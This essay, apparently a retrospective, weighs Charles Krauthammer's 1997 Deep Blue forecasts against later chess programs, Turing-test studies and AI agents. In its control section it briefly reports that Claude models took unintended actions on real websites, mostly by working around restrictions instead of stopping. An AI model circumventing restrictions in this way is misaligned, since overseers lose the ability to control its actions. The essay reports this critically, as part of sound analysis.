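John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in 1956, had no doubt that computers could one day think, but he regretted how Deep Blue had come to win. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for Science, he recalled a Russian mathematician's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that had taught geneticists so much. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

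McCarthy named three things human players do that programs would also need for harder problems. People discard most moves without examining them. They also recognise that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this too, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times over. Finally, people split the board into regions, think about each, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked his readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. Humans would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, but existing programs could no longer search deep enough to play well. Tournament programmers had dropped or neglected these methods because raw computing power won more games. He thought Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computation as a human to play at its level, and he took this as a measure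 of how little anyone understood about intelligence.

Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata were more impressed. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), they tried to explain why the machine played so much better than the year before. Deep Blue had become twice as fast. They estimated that, after all its shortcuts, it still had *b* = 4 or 5 moves to consider at each ply, so each extra ply multiplied the work by *b*. Doubling the speed therefore adds log 2 / log *b* plies, which is half a ply when *b* is 4 and less when *b* is 5. Such a small gain could hardly explain the change that every grandmaster watching had noticed. They therefore credited better chess knowledge, above all the ability to recognise different types of position and weigh the pieces differently in each.

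Simon and Munakata wrote as outsiders and overestimated the opening book, but the builders' later account of the hand-built evaluation supports their main point. That point doesn't refute McCarthy, because they were explaining the improvement between 1996 and 1997, while he was complaining that programmers had let fast hardware make up for missing ideas for thirty years. A program can contain a great deal of knowledge and still teach researchers little about how a mind acquires it. Simon and Munakata nearly concede this when they write that human programming can't supply all the patterns that harder tasks require, and that machines must learn patterns for themselves. They treat that learning as the next task, while McCarthy sees it as scientific work that programmers had put off in order to win tournaments.

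Krauthammer expected speed and power to bring a more general intelligence, and both sides of the dispute cast doubt on that. McCarthy thought computer chess had succeeded by dropping the methods that such an intelligence would need, while Simon and Munakata concluded that "speed alone cannot solve complex problems".

### Chaos and free will

Krauthammer's case for fearing such a machine also requires it to have a will of its own, and his argument for this is the weakest in the essay. He argues that complexity takes a system out of what he calls the mechanistic universe and makes it unpredictable, and that unpredictability in human action is free will.

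Chaos theory doesn't support the first step. It is the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome, and such systems can be entirely mechanical and simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and it gives the same numbers every time. But the gap between two nearly equal starting numbers doubles, on average, at each step, so a difference in the tenth decimal place dominates the result after about 33 steps. Someone who knows the starting number only roughly therefore can't predict the result after 50 steps, even though the rule involves no chance.

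The second step fails too, because unpredictability is not the same as freedom. A coin toss is hard to predict, but it involves no choice by the coin. An honest woman who returns a lost wallet acts freely, even if all her friends could have predicted it. Philosophers disagree about what free will requires, but most accounts tie it to a person's reasons or to some power to do otherwise, and being unable to predict an action doesn't show that either is present.

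The variation in Deep Blue's play came only from the order in which its processors reported their results. If anything, this makes its move less like a choice, since that order had nothing to do with the merits of the position. Krauthammer himself denied that this was free will, because the machine wasn't choosing one path over another. If so, contingency isn't enough for free will, and human beings must have something more. He never says what it is, so he gives no reason to expect that computers will have it.

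### Calm and fear

Gelernter and Krauthammer agreed that machines would probably never feel anything. Gelernter found this reassuring. He accepted that computers might one day be better than people at nearly everything, but said they would still have no inner life, and human beings would go on caring about themselves, one another and, in many cases, God. Prospect's *The next move* was just as calm. It told people who were asking what the machines would do next that they would do nothing, because humans make all the moves.

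A machine without feelings can still do harm. Saletan pointed out that AT&T had used computers to eliminate 85 percent of its telephone operators, who were more intelligent than the computers. If machines can put on any performance, as Gelernter believed, they can put on harmful ones. His reassurance depends on a different claim in his essay, that "Computers do what we make them do, period." A computer does follow its program, but programmers don't always foresee what the program will do, as the king-safety fault in Game One had shown.

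Krauthammer, who found the lack of feelings frightening, made the opposite mistake. A machine without pity or guilt would lack the restraint they place on people, but it would also lack the hatred, envy and enjoyment of power that cause much of the harm people do. Without feelings or goals, it would threaten nobody of its own accord. To be dangerous in the way he imagined, it would need goals, which it could have without feelings, in the modest sense in which Deep Blue pursued checkmate. The danger would then depend far more on what those goals were, and whether anyone could change them, than on whether the machine felt anything.

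Krauthammer's suspicion that machines would never feel also fits poorly with the rest of his essay. Neurons produce pain as well as self-awareness, so his argument from neurons to silicon should apply to both. He doesn't explain why it would exclude pain, or why output should determine whether a machine is intelligent but not whether it feels. Larson rejected the argument from neurons altogether. He wrote that nobody knew how blind computation could give rise to experience, and that expecting a fast enough computer simply to come alive was no less magical than believing in an immaterial soul. Larson was right that "enough complexity" doesn't specify a mechanism, but his comparison goes too far, because consciousness is at least associated with brains, and damage to a brain can take it away.

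Krauthammer later resolved the inconsistency. In his 2003 column on Kasparov's match with the program Fritz, he responded to a grandmaster's joke that the computer felt no embarrassment about a pointless bishop move. Krauthammer wrote that its descendants would eventually feel embarrassment "and much more", since people are only cleverly arranged carbon and they feel. He still considered conscious machines bad news, but he no longer expected the unfeeling creature that had frightened him most in 1997.

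## How the predictions turned out

Krauthammer made his broadest forecasts in *Be Afraid*. His forecasts about chess come from the 1996 Time essay and a November 2003 newspaper column. The table compares these forecasts with what had happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Horizon he gave | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996: the champion "gets shut out, 6-0", and people stop playing computers | "Only a matter of time" | The world champion lost 4–2 in 2006, and no major match followed | Right that the matches would end, wrong about the score |
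| 2003: the best humans can "hold our own for a while" | "For now" | The last known human win under normal tournament conditions came in 2005 | Right, but only briefly |
| 1997: programs that imitate human pattern recognition are "a bust at chess" | None (a judgement on the record so far) | Programs that learn patterns took the lead from 2017 | True in 1997, since reversed |
| 1997: computers might pass the Turing test "in other areas" | "In time" | In 2025 judges took a language model for the human in 73 percent of conversations | Right |
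| 1997: "a more general intelligence" from faster computers | Perhaps "decades more" | The best score on a test of paid freelance work rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year | Right on timing, half right on the cause |
| 1997: self-awareness and autonomous will | "Perhaps a few centuries more" | AI agents carry out whole projects on their own; nobody knows whether any machine is conscious | Much too slow on independent action, open on awareness |
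| 1997: machines grow "beyond our control, even our understanding" | None | Makers can't fully explain their models, and sometimes fail to restrain them | Largely right on understanding, partly right on control |

### Matches after Deep Blue

Writing in Time magazine, Krauthammer expected computers to see farther and farther ahead until matches between people and computers became pointless, just as people had stopped racing cars on foot. Larson rejected most of Krauthammer's beliefs about machines, but he also expected a computer to win all six games of a match one day.

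The best humans remained competitive for several years. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior early in 2003 and 2–2 with X3D Fritz in November. The humans had better conditions than in 1997, at least in Bahrain, where Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of the program. The programs also ran on ordinary commercial computers. Deep Junior examined about three million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed.

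Krauthammer watched Kasparov's last game against X3D Fritz from home, and HeraldNet published his column about it on 22 November 2003. He wrote that computers had been doubling in power every 18 months, but that the great players were adapting and people could "still outsmart" the machines. He cited the third game, in which Kasparov locked the pawns across the whole board and then slowly prepared to advance one on the side where he had more room. By Krauthammer's account, Fritz could calculate 20 moves ahead, but it had no plan and moved its pieces back and forth.

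Fritz's play fits badly with Krauthammer's reading of Game Two. In 1997 he took Deep Blue's play in a closed game as a sign that enough calculation turns into strategy, but Fritz calculated very deeply and still played a closed game with no strategy at all. The likeliest explanation is that Deep Blue's makers had given it knowledge that suited the position in Game Two, while Fritz had none that suited the position it faced. Krauthammer was relieved by the Fritz game, but he did not revisit his theory.

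The relief was justified for about two years. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, the seventh-ranked player in the world, by 5½ to ½, the closest any match came to the predicted shutout. On 21 November 2005 the former champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao, and no human is known to have beaten a top program under normal tournament conditions since. Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn at the end of 2006. He drew four games and lost two, one because he overlooked a checkmate in one move. The computer scientist Monty Newborn said, "The science is done," and there were no more major matches.

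Grandmasters still play programs, often with a head start. In 2020 David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when it played without one of its knights. Krauthammer was wrong that the world championship would consist of "one box playing another". People still compete for their own world championship and programs have separate ones, as his comparison with foot races might have suggested.

### How pattern recognition came back

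Programs like Deep Blue kept improving for another two decades. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess skill of the people who wrote their evaluation functions eventually limited these programs.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed that limit. Their program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge. It used a neural network, a large formula whose numbers (together called θ) are set by training instead of by hand. For any position the network gives a probability **p** for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search that spends most of its effort on the moves the network likes, and this produces an improved set of move probabilities,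 **π**. When the game ends with result *z*, training changes θ so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's predicted result was far from the actual one. The second is large when the network's initial move probabilities differed from those the search produced, and the third keeps the numbers in θ from growing too big. Training on the search's output therefore improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

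AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program of the older type, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues called this selective search "arguably" more human-like. Krauthammer had treated pattern recognition and the imitation of human thought as one method, but AlphaZero succeeded through pattern recognition without being taught to think like a person.

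In August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, its developers also added a small neural network that scores positions inside the usual deep search. The network is fast because a typical move changes only part of its calculation. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63 percent of the points against the version with the handwritten formula. The developers removed the handwritten formula in version 16.1, released in 2024.

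In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from ten million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained a network to predict the resulting 15 billion or so estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the best, without considering any replies. Memorization can't explain its play, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

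In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, a gap that *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also points out. Ratings earned against different opponents aren't strictly comparable, but a difference of about 600 points is large. It probably arises because programs that search punish mistakes that people miss when short of time.

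Krauthammer had written that with enough power "calculation becomes intuition". That describes the network trained on Stockfish's estimates much better than it describes Deep Blue. The estimates would have taken one processor 8,864 days to compute, and training compressed them into a network that picks a strong move without calculating ahead. Krauthammer expected intuition to come from faster calculation, and his essay left out training.

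The strongest programs of 2026 combine learned evaluation with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists 19 April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. But *Chessformer* (2026) describes several elite tournaments in which Leela, with a new network, finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish. Stockfish's developers, however, say their program consistently takes first place. They train its network on positions scored by a Leela network.

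### Turing tests in conversation

Machines took 28 years to pass the Turing test outside chess, as Krauthammer had hoped or feared they would. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges spend five minutes exchanging written messages with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was the person. Unlike Game Two, this was a real blind test. The experiment covered 1,023 games, with 126 students and 158 people recruited online.

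The judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 got 56 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 percent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38.

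The researchers later repeated the five-minute test with 205 new participants, this time for fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the judges took the newer GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time and ELIZA 17 percent of the time.

The models' success may have depended largely on the researchers' instruction. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish with no time limit, and predicted that the model would fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3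 were undecided, which is too small a sample to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. In 23 rounds the judges named colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in only two of those rounds.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They used GPT-4, an older model, so their result is a better argument against careless testing than against the later passes. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear convincingly.

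The forecast was right, at least for ordinary conversation. It mattered to Krauthammer because he thought a machine nobody could tell from a human deserved the word "intelligence", but that view has held up less well. Jones and Bergen say that passing the test shows neither human intelligence nor consciousness. The judges had often taken typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, and Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

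### General intelligence and computing power

A better measure of general ability is whether one system can do many kinds of useful work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests this by giving real, paid freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

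The agent still failed on more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out work that can't be done remotely. But Krauthammer predicted only "a more general intelligence", and the agent is certainly that compared with a machine that could only play chess. It took a little under three decades, so his "decades" was a good guess at a time when many informed people would have said much longer or never.

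Krauthammer was only half right that "computer speed and power" would bring about machine intelligence. Nobody could have trained today's AI models on the computers of 1997. But chess, where the effects of hardware and software are easier to separate, shows that software mattered a great deal too. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, and better software made up for nearly all of the difference. AlphaZero needed enormous computing power, including 5,000 specialised chips to play its training games, but it used most of that power to learn. Ruoss and colleagues found that larger networks played better, but suspected that catching up with Stockfish might require a better design instead of a larger network.

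Language models also depend on learning, acquiring their abilities by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. People wrote nearly all of that text, so the models draw on recorded human knowledge as well as computing power. They support one part of Krauthammer's argument better than Deep Blue did, because nobody wrote a rule for each thing they can do, and much of what they can do emerged from training on a much simpler task.

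### Will, awareness and control

Krauthammer grouped "self-awareness, contingency, and autonomous will" together and allowed a few centuries for all three. They have turned out to be very different problems, and contingency is the easy one. Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness to their network's first five moves on Lichess so that opponents couldn't beat it by repeating a game, but no one would call that a step towards a will.

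If autonomy means pursuing a goal without instructions for each step, machines achieved it less than thirty years after the essay. An agent in the Remote Labor Index gets a description of a project and has to decide what to do first, which tools to use and when it has finished. But it does not choose whether to take the job, and Krauthammer plainly meant more than this. He had in mind a creature with purposes of its own. Whether today's systems have such purposes depends on what counts as a purpose.

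Krauthammer's prediction about consciousness cannot be judged, because the Turing test results don't bear on it, as Jones and Bergen themselves warn in Dolan's account, and no other accepted test exists. Krauthammer was less sure of his timing by 2003, when he wrote that machines with feelings were "centuries (decades?) away".

His forecast about understanding has held up better, although the reason for the difficulty has changed. People could read all of Deep Blue's rules, and tracing a decision was impractical only because it involved billions of positions. A learned network may choose its move in a single pass that anyone can record in full, but nothing in the record labels what the numbers represent. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network of this sort, which has 15 layers, each with 32 "attention heads" that relate the squares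 of the board to one another. Playing without search, the network won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Researchers must find out what the network's parts do before they can explain one of its moves. *Beyond Search-Imitation* already builds on this research.

The evidence on control is more mixed. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These were failures of control of a kind that Deep Blue could not have produced. But Krauthammer's phrase "ever beyond our control" suggests a creation that has permanently escaped its makers, and these incidents fall far short of that.

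### The sceptics' forecasts

The sceptics made forecasts too, and most did worse. Before the Philadelphia match, Kasparov said a computer would beat the best human in 2010 or maybe never. In 1997 The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. It took under twenty years. According to *Computer Go*, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. The Go programmer David Fotland, quoted in the same article, did much better than Hut. He said brute-force search was worthless for Go and a program would have to recognise patterns, which is roughly how AlphaGo won.

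Larson wrote that most six-year-olds could easily beat the best computers at basic conversation. That was true in 1997, and he argued that it should stay true because even a short exchange draws on an effectively infinite store of facts, which no computer could use in real time. He imagined a program that could order a sandwich perfectly but would fail if the waiter asked about the weather. Larson was right that programmers could never write out all the answers in advance, but his forecast about conversation failed because he did not foresee that a machine could learn to answer from examples.

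Selmer Bringsjord made a bolder prediction in MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998). He proposed a contest in which a computer and a master storyteller each write a story of under 500 words from the same opening sentence, and predicted that computers would never win. He and a colleague had given his program, Brutus.1, a mathematical definition of betrayal, and it could write short tales of betrayal, self-deception and evil. But it lacked other great themes, such as unrequited love, revenge and jealousy. He argued that good stories need an author who can feel what it is like to be the characters.

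Bringsjord's reason for saying "never" looks weaker now, because GPT-4.5 kept up an invented character well enough to convince most judges, and no one has shown that it felt anything while doing so. His prediction is still hard to refute, and passing for human in a chat is not the same as beating a master at fiction. He also thought deception was so complex that the machines of 1998 could not pass the Turing test. Jones now describes the test as a game about lying and says models "seem to be really good" at it. Bringsjord was close on chess, where he gave machines another ten years to defeat grandmasters in tournament after tournament.

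Gelernter was the most accurate about what computers would be able to do. He allowed that they might surpass people at nearly everything, write vivid prose and fluent poetry, and be someone's best friend. He could accept all this because he didn't think any performance would prove that a machine had a mind, which also makes his central claim impossible to check against events. His assurance that computers do what we make them do has proved less accurate, as the behaviour of Anthropic's models shows.

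### Later readings of the essay

Jonathan Last returned to the essay on 16 February 2011, the week IBM's Watson computer played *Jeopardy!* on television. In *Watson. HAL. A.I* he called the essay "absolutely worth revisiting" and reprinted the passage containing the timescales of decades and centuries and Campbell's remark about never knowing for sure. He did not assess the forecasts, and in 2011 there was little evidence to assess them by.

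After ChatGPT arrived, other writers returned to the match. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* compares the shock of the new chatbots with that of Deep Blue's win on 11 May 1997. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) observes that losing to a chess computer is now "normal and expected". It also quotes Kasparov, who later called Deep Blue "as intelligent as your alarm clock", though he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. Krauthammer had closed his essay with Kasparov's earlier admission that he was scared by something well beyond his understanding.
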